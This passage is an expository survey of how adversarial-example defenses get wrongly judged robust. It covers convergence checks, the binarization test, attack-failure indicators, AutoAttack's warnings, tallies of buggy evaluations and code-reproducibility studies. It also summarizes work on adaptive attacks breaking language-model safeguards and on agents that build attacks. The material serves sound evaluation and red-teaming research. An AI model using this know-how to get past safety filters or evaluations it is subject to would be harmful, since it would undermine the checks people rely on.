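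Doubling the number of steps should not raise the attack success rate. If it does, the original attack stopped too early or its steps were too short. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million. They see little excuse for stopping early, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. However, an attack whose gradient is zero also passes this check, because the image never changes and the success rate is the same after 200 steps as after 100.

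A larger perturbation budget should never make an attack less successful. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because the attack can turn every image solid gray. This check exposed errors in Sabre's evaluation. If accuracy levels off well above zero as the budget grows, that suggests the attack cannot move the images far enough from the originals.

With no limit on the perturbation, the model's accuracy should fall to 0%, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If it doesn't, the attack usually has no useful gradient or gets stuck. AttackBench (Cinà et al.) recorded this unlimited success rate for each implementation. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of the BB attack, which works backward from a misclassified image, succeeded on only 38% to 43% of images. Passing the check is weak evidence that an attack is strong, since even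 one-step FGSM reached about 98%.

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) gives a recent example of a published result that should have looked suspicious. A malware detector called PAD-SMA had kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no perturbation limit. The detector takes yes-or-no features, but gradient attacks produce fractions, and crudely rounding these makes the attacks much weaker. An attack designed for yes-or-no features succeeded on 36.34% of programs with fewer than ten changes, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit. Even a perfect attack with no limit can fall short of 100%, because malware must still work after the attacker changes it, and some programs may have no working version that the detector classifies as harmless.

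Gradient attacks should also find more adversarial examples than random noise does. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images, starting far from the original and moving closer after each success. Random search is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tries have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. So if noise finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack has a serious fault.

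Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. A white-box attacker has that information and more, so a gradient-free attack should rarely succeed on an image where the gradient attack failed. If it often does, the defense is probably masking its gradients. This test can miss masking in randomized defenses, which tend to defeat gradient-free attacks as well.

Testers who have the code can also remove the components meant to provide security and attack the rest, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. If the attack still fails, some other component is blocking it. This test would probably have exposed SHIELD's forgotten crop, which remains after the JPEG compression is removed. For randomized defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to one value and confirming that the attack then succeeds.

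The list comes with a warning that it is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Mądry and colleagues' defense, among the strongest known at the time, did not satisfy every item, and an ineffective defense might satisfy them all.

### Planting an adversarial example

The checklist also recommends trying a new attack on a model that the tester has broken on purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues turned this advice into a standard procedure, the binarization test. It builds a weak copy of the defense for each test image:

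1. Take one image and make 999 altered copies, moving each pixel by at most 95% of the budget. Make one more copy in which every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down. This is the planted example.
2. Run all the copies and the original through the defended network except for its last layer, and record the features, which are the numbers that the last layer would receive.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the planted example and the other for everything else. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
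4. Shift the boundary between the classes until it almost touches the planted example, and scale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as those of the original model.
5. Run the defense's published attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

An adversarial example now exists within the perturbation budget, so an attack that finds none has failed. The features come from the defended network, so anything in it that makes its gradients unreliable is still present. Scaling the logits helps preserve these gradient problems. Without it, the new layer could remove the huge logits of a distilled network, and a weak attack could pass the test.

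The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%. For comparison, the tester also tries random points within the allowed region on the same classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues used 200 random points inside the region and 200 at its corners. If random search scores about as well as the attack, the test was too easy to show that the attack works.

They applied the test to 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and the other two were new cases. Sarkar and colleagues' attack scored 4% on the test, and reading their code then revealed the unfrozen batch normalization. The repaired attack scored 100%.

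The other new case was ML-LOO, which has a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on such a defense must fool the classifier without triggering the detector, so the planted example must be one the detector accepts. But an attack that ignored the detector could still pass if the detector rarely rejected anything near the image. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, where the detector rejects the planted example and the attack must find an input that triggers the detector.

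ML-LOO's published attack, which ignored the detector, scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

### Where the binarization test goes wrong

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. EMPIR's attack scored 100% even though it aimed away from the model's own prediction instead of the true label. The test's two-class model classifies its starting image correctly by construction, so the predicted and true labels always match and the error has no effect. The test checks the attack but not the program that calls it. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the error to an integration bug, where a correct function receives the wrong input.

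The other defense that passed the test trains on adversarial examples built from differences between images' features. The test was too easy for this defense, because random search succeeded on more than 75% of its images even with 9,999 altered copies per image instead of 999. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more copies would have exposed the weak attack.

The tester has to choose how hard to make the test. Placing the boundary closer to the planted example makes it harder by leaving fewer adversarial points to find. Zimmermann and colleagues varied this setting on a defense that tries to keep the features of different classes apart. The defense had 32.32% robust accuracy against PGD, 8.16% against AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD, and 0.71% against AutoAttack's smallest-change attack. As the test became harder, the first two attacks' test scores fell while the third's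 stayed at 100%, so the harder settings distinguished the most effective attack from the weaker ones.

One recommended test starts with the hardest setting and eases it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then compares the attack's score with that of random search. A tester could keep easing the setting until a poor attack passes. The comparison with random search limits this, but the recommendation doesn't specify exactly how large the gap between the two scores has to be.

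An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defenses failed it, probably because even better attacks exist. All 13 defenses were weak, so the study can't show how often a good evaluation of a truly robust model would fail the test. But nine of the stronger attacks passed, which suggests that a competent attack can usually pass the test.

The test also has to be adapted to each unusual kind of classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for two defenses whose last layer was not linear, but they expect adapting it to classifiers based on generative models to be difficult or impossible. Planting a known answer also works for testing verifiers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) credits SoundnessBench, the test set with hidden counterexamples, with revealing bugs in three established verifiers.

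### Monitoring an attack as it runs

Pintor and colleagues wrote a program that records what happens during an ordinary attack and checks for six signs that the attack isn't working properly, which they call indicators of attack failure.

| Indicator | When it gives an alarm | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
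| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned something else | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defense |
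| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | Change the loss |

The unstable-predictions indicator compares the loss at the image, $L_0$, with the losses $L_1, \dots, L_{100}$ at random points within 0.001 of it:

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

If the loss at the image is 2.0 and nearby losses differ from it by 0.5 on average, V is 25% and the program raises an alarm. Pintor and colleagues set the 10% threshold using the same defenses on which they tested the indicators, which would normally be a weakness. But V was about 41% for k-Winners-Take-All, 100% for the defense with random transformations, and about 3% or less for the others, so any threshold between 10% and 30% would have given the same result.

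To measure convergence, the program keeps the best loss found so far, $\hat L$, written so that lower is better for the attacker. After n steps it computes

$$D = \frac{\hat L_{n-10} - \hat L_n}{\hat L_{\max} - \hat L_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the loss starts at 4.0, reaches 1.5 ten steps before the end, and finishes at 1.0. Then D is 0.5/3.0, or 17%, and the attack should have run longer. A ten-step attack that makes any progress has D = 100%, because the last ten steps are the whole run. Ensemble Diversity's original test triggered the alarm for this reason. The alarm was justified there, but a ten-step attack that converged in three steps would also trigger it.

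The program needs several indicators because a single indicator can miss some faults. On a network trained by defensive distillation, V and D were both 0 because the loss never changed. The loss therefore appeared stable and the attack appeared to have converged. But the zero gradient triggered the first indicator, and the attack without a budget failed on all ten images that Pintor and colleagues tried.

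Pintor and colleagues also tested a defense that combines JPEG compression of images with a layer that distorts the gradient. Attacking the bare network and transferring the images to the defended one made the defense look strong, with robust accuracy of 74% in one test. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, transferred in the same way, left 51% and 70%. The transfer-failure indicator gave an alarm in all three tests. Attacking the whole defense with BPDA reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

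Pintor and colleagues tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one with 100 steps of PGD, and no indicator raised an alarm for either. The results were less clear for six other models from leading conferences. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable.

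That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An unbounded attack can get stuck far from the original image, where an attack limited to 8/255 would never reach. Pintor and colleagues did not find better adversarial examples for these models. For one model, though, the unbounded attack failed on all ten images while the measured robust accuracy was 90%, which is a much stronger reason for suspicion.

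### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack gives its own warnings, one of which came from the ranking that Croce and colleagues maintain. They noticed that on k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. The final figure was 18.50%, far below the 52.4% that the defense's creators had reported but still too high, since running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

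AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, and only on images that survived the gradient attacks, so each success is one they missed. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in a test set of 10,000. This automates the checklist's comparison of gradient and gradient-free attacks.

The project added automatic checks in September 2021, according to its news page as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, four of these checks run before the attack starts. They look for answers that vary at random, outputs in an unsuitable range, models that change while they run, and too few classes for some of the attacks. Pintor and colleagues say their indicators inspired the warnings about randomness and zero gradients.

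These checks can miss a model accidentally left in training mode. An unfrozen batch normalization layer gives the same outputs each time it processes the same batch, so repeating a batch reveals no randomness. This may be why Sarkar and colleagues got no warning from their AutoAttack test. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the outputs vary, so the check should detect it.

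A warning helps only if the tester sees it and has a better attack to run. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built models that AutoAttack could not evaluate reliably. They placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only that network, for one epoch or less, with a tiny learning rate. Although every component was differentiable, 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered the models' accuracy by only a few points, while a variant of BPDA fooled them on nearly every image.

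Square Attack could partly get around this masking, so Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and picked one at random for each query. Square Attack decides whether to keep a change by comparing the model's outputs before and after it, which is unreliable when the model keeps switching. In the most extreme CIFAR-10 case, an ensemble built from adversarially trained classifiers kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble.

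AutoAttack detected the randomness, but it only printed a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call "easy-to-miss" and had overlooked themselves. It also suggested using its version for randomized models, which contains only gradient attacks. A tester who follows this advice therefore loses Square Attack and the warning that depends on it.

AutoAttack can mislead testers who transfer its images to another model. Pintor and colleagues point out that it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. If a tester generates images on an undefended model and then runs them through the defended one, each failed attack supplies an unmodified image that the defended model is likely to classify correctly.

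### Which tests find which faults

The table compares the methods on faults from the cases in earlier sections. Some entries rest on experiments, but most follow from how each test works.

| Fault | Checks on numbers | Binarization test | Indicators | AutoAttack's warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfrozen batch normalization | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
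| Attack ignores a detector | Sometimes | Yes, with the inverted test | Yes | No |
| Attack aims away from the predicted label | Only image by image | No | No | No |
| Budget in the wrong units | Only at large budgets | Sometimes | No | No |

AutoAttack's warnings have many negative entries because they cover only AutoAttack's own run and can't detect a fault in a separate attack that the tester wrote.

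The last row is the most worrying, because an attack with the wrong budget otherwise works correctly. If the code allows a change of two brightness steps instead of eight, the gradients are sound, the loss converges, and the attack succeeds when the limit is removed. The binarization test helps only if the planted example is eight steps away, out of the attack's reach. If the code that plants it uses the same mistaken budget, the example is only two steps away and the attack passes. Measuring the change in the finished images on the original pixel scale would reveal the error.

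No single method is enough for a defense with several faults. An ordinary reader can apply the checks on numbers, but they don't locate the bug. The indicators point to a particular step of the attack, which makes it easier to fix, but they detect only known failures of gradient attacks. The binarization test works with any kind of attack and doesn't require the tester to guess the fault in advance, but a failing score doesn't identify the cause.

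### Newer tools

Cinà and colleagues publish AttackBench's optimality scores in an online ranking, which they can update without rerunning the older attacks. The scores help a tester choose a good implementation, but they can't establish that an attack suits a new defense, because each score is an average over a fixed set of networks. The binarization test checks whether the attack suits the defense. No implementation matched the best known result on every network, so Cinà and colleagues recommend combining attacks.

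In the spirit of the indicators, Durgule logs the loss, whether the model's answer is wrong, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients at each step of an attack. The similarity is close to 1 when the attack keeps moving in one direction, near 0 when the gradient changes erratically, and negative when it swings back and forth. An attack that keeps stepping over a peak in the loss would therefore show negative values, a sign that its steps are too large.

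Talluri's AUTO-ART checks for gradient masking before running a full set of attacks. It uses the first-order stationarity condition, which estimates how much more an attack could gain by following the gradient within the perturbation budget. The estimate is zero when the attack has converged or when the gradient has vanished, so a tester has to check for zero gradients separately. AUTO-ART can also run automatically whenever a programmer changes the code, as ordinary software tests do.

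Talluri reports that the screening was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure measures false alarms, but a tester also needs to know how many models with masked gradients the screening misses.

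## Why do these mistakes keep getting published?

Defenders test their work more carefully than they used to. In 2017 almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues found one in about a third of defense papers in 2018 and in nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, they still lowered the results of every one.

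"Nearly all" is a slight overstatement. According to their own case notes, the creators of two of the thirteen defenses tried no adaptive attack, and a third paper had no explicit analysis of one. The yearly shares also come from different sets of defenses, each chosen by critics. The rise is too steep to be explained by those differences, but it did not stop the failures.

### What went wrong in thirteen tests

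The table gives robust accuracy unless it states otherwise.

| Defense | Original test | New attack | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% | Code: unstable arithmetic |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 | Code: wrong label |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 8.5% of attacks succeed | all succeed | Debatable: no sign function |
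| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Debatable: code and appendix disagree |
| Temporal Dependency | attacks often fail with no limit | all succeed | Debatable: suspected bug |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Method: few steps, weak transfer attacks |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected | Method: attack made images that were easy to detect |
| Generative classifiers | above 0% at ε = 25/255 | 0% at ε = 8/255 | Method: attack too complicated |
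| Sparse Fourier Transform | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | half the images fooled with about 15 | Method: nobody attacked the whole defense |
| New training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | Method: unsuitable loss |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | Method: ten steps |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Method: ignored the randomness |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% | 11% | Method: loss rewarded wasted changes |

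Some defenses remained partly robust. Tramèr and colleagues could not push the accuracy of the network inside ME-Net below 10%, even without the step that hides and rebuilds pixels, although the network was trained without adversarial examples. A second version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept 37% accuracy, down from an original 55%, which is still less than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

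### How many were bugs?

Two of the thirteen tests had clear coding errors, and three more are debatable. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" left out the sign function, reportedly on purpose. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the network's answers. Its appendix describes an attack that averages the gradient over several blends, but the code averaged finished adversarial images, which makes the attack much weaker. Temporal Dependency detects tampered speech recordings by transcribing the first part separately and comparing it with the full transcript. The attack used to test it failed too often even with no limit on the change to the recording, which suggests a bug, but nobody could confirm this because the attack code was not public.

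Two other re-evaluations add nine defenses. Athalye and colleagues broke seven in 2018 and traced the masked gradients to the defenses' designs, so none of these counts as a bug. Zimmermann and colleagues found two new cases, one with unfrozen batch normalization and one whose attack ignored a detector. This brings the total to 22 defenses, of which 3 had clear code faults, 3 are debatable and 16 faced attacks that were too weak or unsuitable. Bugs therefore explain about 14% of the failures, or about 27% if the debatable cases are included.

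The true share could easily be higher. Critics usually stop once they break a defense, and they can do that without finding the bug in its original test. Tramèr and colleagues read EMPIR's code and broke the defense with a simple attack, but they did not report the wrong label, which Zimmermann and colleagues found two years later. One failure can also have several causes. The test of k-Winners-Take-All used too few steps, but when Pintor and colleagues repeated it, the attack also discarded adversarial examples it had already found.

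The better-known cases since 2020 tend to involve code faults, such as those in Sabre and in the gradient code used to test diffusion-based purification. But people found these faults by reading code closely, so the cases are weak evidence of how common bugs are.

The 22 defenses are not a random sample either. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said he mostly ignores defenses that add a small change to adversarial training, because he believes most of their results are roughly right. He studies the ones that look strange, and acknowledged that this inflates his success rate.

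### Checking only the bad news

Authors look harder for a bug after a bad result than after a good one, and the same thing seems to happen in other sciences. Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman said that physicists looked harder for an error when their number was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his. Feynman's account is an anecdote, but it describes the same mechanism.

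Several of the thirteen papers contain warning signs that were overlooked or misread. Error Correcting Codes presented its impossible accuracy curve as "crucial evidence" of real robustness. Ensemble Diversity reported 30.4% accuracy at ε = 0.02, compared with 27.8% for one of the best adversarially trained models, but its main text did not discuss this surprising result. For Mixup Inference, an attack designed for the defense did little more damage than one that did not account for it, which should also have raised suspicion.

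The mistakes sometimes hurt the defenses themselves, which suggests that the authors had not noticed them. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" evaluates an input partly by counting the attack steps needed to change the model's answer, and this part of the defense also lacked the sign function. Tramèr and colleagues think the defense would probably have worked better with it. ME-Net's creators also trained a version on adversarial examples, which they made with the same weak attack they used for testing. That version kept 32% accuracy, while the same network kept over 40% with adversarial training alone.

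A persuasive theory can also discourage further checking. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that defenders often have a good story about why their method works, but the attacks actually fail for another reason. His example was defensive distillation. Its creators credited the way one network teaches another, but the attacks failed because rounding had erased the gradient.

Critics look for results that are too high, so none of this shows how often errors lower a result. In one known case, the DEEPSEC comparison reimplemented PGD-based training poorly, which made someone else's defense look weak. One-sided checking would also lead to errors like this, since people have less reason to question a low score for a method they did not invent.

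### What referees could have seen

Peer reviewers could have caught the worst of these errors without running the code. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted papers with impossible numbers in both 2023 and 2024, and Carlini found them in the published plots. The 2023 paper claimed robustness to changes of 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. It also reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of an image's pixels still could not fool the classifier. On MNIST, almost every digit lies entirely inside that area, so the attacker could erase the digit and draw another.

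At least seven of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues studied also contained a suspicious figure, though some look suspicious only in hindsight. The Sparse Fourier Transform paper, for example, claimed over 75% accuracy against an attacker who could change 55 pixels of an MNIST digit, which is improbable because changing 25 is enough to make people change their minds about which digit they see. But researchers reported that in 2019, after the paper appeared in 2018, so its referees could not have known it. Critics looking for faults also have an advantage over referees who are judging a whole paper. Some papers also gave referees few results to check. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in "The Odds are Odd", partly because it reported little beyond its detection rates.

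Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had "no idea" why referees missed even the impossible numbers, but he guessed that people underestimate how hard the problem is. He argued that a referee who received a claimed proof of P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science, would be suspicious and ask for an expert, but that a claim to have solved adversarial examples doesn't cause the same alarm. He also wrote that the referees were either unable to do the job or too overworked to do it properly, noting that they are volunteers who often receive a stack of papers right after finishing their own. His guess fits the two papers, but it comes from one frustrated critic, and two papers can't show how well the conference's referees usually do.

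Referees may also favor bold claims, since a defense that seems to beat adversarial training is more exciting than one that matches it. The re-evaluations can't test this because they cover accepted papers, not similar papers with more modest results that referees may have rejected.

Very few people check defenses after they are published. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 of them. He told Cognitive Revolution that papers he co-wrote had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than all other papers combined, at least until about a year earlier. Yet he estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people could do this work, and that breaking Sabre took him only "an hour or 2". He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such defense at a top security conference before he does. If he is right about these numbers, defenses go unchecked because few of the people who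 could check them want to.

### Skill, method and motive

Finding the right attack takes practice. Carlini said in the interview that one of his first two ideas usually works on an image defense, because he has seen so many of these defenses fail in similar ways. A defender who has spent a year on one method lacks that experience. Attackers can also work from a vague hunch, because a wrong guess only means a failed attempt.

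Pintor and colleagues also argue that researchers mostly neglected the 2019 checklist because it is not easy to apply, and they cite the thirteen defenses as evidence. However, the Sparse Fourier Transform paper dates from 2018, and several of the others appeared at conferences only months after the checklist, so their authors had little or no time to follow it.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses with published techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the defenders' own, so they don't think the tools were missing or too hard to use. For the Sparse Fourier Transform, they wrote the filtering step so that software could compute its gradient, then ran an existing attack without further changes. The typical adversarial example changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. By contrast, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" attacked its own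 defense with a loss that combined four goals, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first goal outweighed the other three.

They think defenders often copy an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own. They suspect that critics are partly responsible, because papers that break defenses normally show only the attack that worked and leave out the failed attempts and the reasoning. This would explain why adaptive testing spread so quickly without producing reliable results, since defenders could copy the attacks from those papers but could not learn from them how to design new ones.

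Better habits alone would not have prevented every failure. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training is an example. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to survive, and wrote that its creators seemed to have done everything right. But the original attack had a subtle flaw that careful people can miss. The defense has one detector for each class, and an attacker only needs to fool the detector for the class that the model currently predicts. The original attack also tried to raise the scores of all the other wrong classes' detectors, which wasted part of its perturbation budget.

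The tools also had flaws. A defender who followed good practice and used a standard library could still get an attack that returned its last step instead of its best one. Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers have invented attacks much faster than they have improved the methods for testing them.

Motives are harder to measure, but a defender who breaks their own new defense usually has no paper left to publish, so the person best placed to find the flaw has the least to gain from finding it. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers that crowds out careful evaluation. They add that standard attacks already public when the defenses appeared were often enough to reveal the flaws.

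However, the pursuit of higher numbers can't be the whole problem. Variants of adversarial training also compete for places in a public ranking, yet Carlini trusts most of their results. These variants keep the model ordinary enough for a standard attack to work, so their creators don't have to design the decisive test themselves. The need to design that test fits the thirteen cases better than ambition alone, although Carlini has not attacked most of the variants, so his trust doesn't prove that their results are correct.

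### What the defenders say

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the creators of all thirteen defenses before publishing, and twelve teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. Their replies are good evidence that the breaks are real, but they don't explain why the original tests missed them. Some defenders gave reasons for particular choices, such as leaving out the sign function. Diallo and Patras answered criticism of Sabre by saying that their released code was incomplete. Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claims about TAR and thanked several of their critics.

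These replies point more to honest error than to deception. They also show that defenders and critics can agree on the numbers but disagree about whether a choice was a mistake.

### Whether the pattern continues

These mistakes have continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They judged adaptive testing in this area to be "strictly *worse*" than it was for adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. If they are right, the improvement in testing between 2017 and 2020 did not carry over to language models.

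Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models also make honest mistakes easier. A defense may filter a model's answers using a program much like the judge that later scores them. The filter then blocks what the judge would mark as harmful, and the defense gets a nearly perfect score even if both miss the same dangerous answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. When testing safeguards against fine-tuning, the attacker searches the model's weights, a space often a thousand times larger than the space of possible input changes, and has many more settings to get wrong.

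Some see progress in the field because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they say resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Both sides have the same difficulty, because the evidence that newer models are safer comes from the kind of test that has so often been wrong.

Checking defenses may become easier. In the same interview, Carlini described experiments in which language models could often break a defense that he had rewritten as about 20 clean lines of code, but failed on the messy code that researchers release. That was in 2025, before *Claudini* (2026) described agents that develop attacks. Inexpensive agents could attack every submitted defense, which would help most with the cases that take an expert an hour or two and that nobody now examines.

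## What has releasing code changed?

In 2017, Brendel and Bethge argued that rounding had made a saturated network look robust. They did not have the original code, so they had to train their own copy of the network. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied, either from a public page or by asking for it.

They looked for reasons each defense might fail, first in the paper and then in its source code, and built their attacks from that list. In the code they found, for example, the unstable arithmetic in Error Correcting Codes and the mismatch between the attack code and the appendix in Mixup Inference. Someone who read only either paper could have suspected a problem but could not have found its cause.

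Critics can often break a defense using only its code. Explaining why the original test failed to break it usually also requires the attack code, which authors don't always release. For this reason, the suspected bug in Temporal Dependency's test remains unconfirmed.

### How much released code works

The largest count is in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023). They collected every paper they could find that trained a machine-learning model and appeared at one of the four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Then they looked for the code and tried to run it, which took about eight person-years.

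| Stage | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| In the study | 744 | 100% |
| Code available | 298 | 40% |
| Code runs | about 130 | 18% |
| Code reproduces the paper's results | 59 | 8% |

They judged results fairly generously, counting one as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure and keeping the better result when two attempts differed. But they spent at most an hour getting each program to run and at most ten hours training a model, so some of the failures would have succeeded with more time. Only 17% of the releases included a trained model. One program, from a paper that claimed a performance gain, printed only "DONE!" and gave no performance figures.

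Most of those papers are not about adversarial examples. The work behind AutoAdvExBench, a set of 75 defenses for AI agents to break, gives a rougher figure for defenses in particular. Carlini and colleagues started from about 612,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code. After a few hours of effort on each, they could reproduce 46, or 22%. They stress that the other papers may be correct, since the usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions. Still, anyone checking a published defense from its code can expect to get stuck, more often than not, before running the first attack.

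Papers at machine-learning conferences may have code available more often than those at security conferences. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, drew 100 empirical papers at random from NeurIPS 2025 and found code for 87. The 40% figure for security conferences covers an earlier decade and a different field, so the two can't be compared directly. For only 8% of the papers, the researchers' auditing program found the code that produced every result it traced.

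Conference rules mostly encourage code release without checking the code. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible* (2026), most policies consist of statements or checklists, which do not guarantee that anyone independent has run the experiments. Iversen and colleagues add that reviewers at machine-learning conferences rarely compare the checklists with the code, because volunteers don't have enough time to read an unfamiliar program. One proposed remedy is for journals to record which outside teams have verified a paper's code after publication.

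Some people do this checking as research in its own right. According to *MLRC 2026* (2026), the annual Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is now an official track of NeurIPS. It accepted 16 papers for December 2026, while the main conferences publish thousands each year.

### What artifact reviewers check

Some conferences also have volunteers run the code, a process called artifact evaluation. A software-engineering conference introduced it in 2011 as a voluntary step, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes it as common practice at most leading venues today.

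USENIX Security, one of the four conferences that Olszewski and colleagues studied, has awarded three kinds of badges since 2022. "Available" means that at least part of the material is public, "functional" means that it runs, and "reproduced" means that it gives the paper's results. In 2022, authors submitted material for 114 papers, of which 107 earned the "available" badge, 98 "functional" and 65 "reproduced".

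*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that authors at ACM conferences can decline artifact evaluation without penalty, and that at most venues the evaluation comes after acceptance. A failed evaluation at those venues therefore doesn't keep a paper out.

Badges can also become outdated. Olszewski and colleagues followed the authors' instructions for 19 of the 2022 papers and agreed with the committee's badges on 15. Most of the disagreements arose because software packages had since changed or because the authors had shared some files only with the committee.

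It is harder to tell whether artifact evaluation has led more authors to share code. Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before 2020, when USENIX Security set up its committee, with the share from 2020 on, and found no significant difference (p = 0.068). The test seems poorly suited to the question, because it apparently pooled all four conferences, and the other three had no committee during the years studied. It also used little data. If it used one figure per year, there are only 120 ways to divide the ten years into seven early and three late, so only a very consistent change would have been significant.

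*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites this study as showing that the committees improved neither the availability nor the functionality of code. Olszewski and colleagues tested only availability, because they had too few cases to test functionality, but they report that code submitted to the committee worked more often than code that was not. The badge may not have caused this difference, since researchers who submit code may be the ones who had already tidied it up.

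### Why a reproducible result can still be wrong

None of the three badges requires the experiment to be good. Olszewski and colleagues define reproducibility as getting a study's results again from its own code and data, and replicability as answering the same question by a different method. They say their study covers only reproducibility: "Bad code that leads to erroneous claims will propagate throughout a reproducibility study."

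The test of the defense by Sarkar and colleagues left the batch normalization layers unfrozen. A volunteer who reran it would have got about 60% robust accuracy, matched that to the paper and awarded the top badge, although a sound attack reduces accuracy to 1% or less. Rerunning EMPIR's test would have misled a volunteer in the same way, because its attack received the wrong label on every run.

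Some bugs make a result easier to reproduce. If an attack's gradient is always zero, each image stays at its random starting point, so the score hardly changes between runs and stays well within a 5% tolerance. The score of a working attack on an unusual defense can vary much more. RepNoise's original test, for example, gave the same score every time until Qi and colleagues shuffled the training data.

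Rerunning an experiment also leaves any mistake in its design in place, even if the code runs without errors. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a manual review in which Arp and colleagues found that 60% of 30 security papers from leading conferences assumed an unsuitable kind of attacker.

Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with a little under two-thirds. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) reports that whether a paper's authors had released code made no significant difference to his success. But Raff wrote new programs from the papers' descriptions instead of running the authors' code. His study therefore shows that authors who share code don't describe their methods noticeably better, but it did not test how useful the code is for finding bugs.

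A second implementation is the better check for attacks, and it is how Carlini exposed DEEPSEC's weak version of FGSM. Releasing code makes this check much easier, since a critic can keep the defended model and replace only the attack.

### RobustBench

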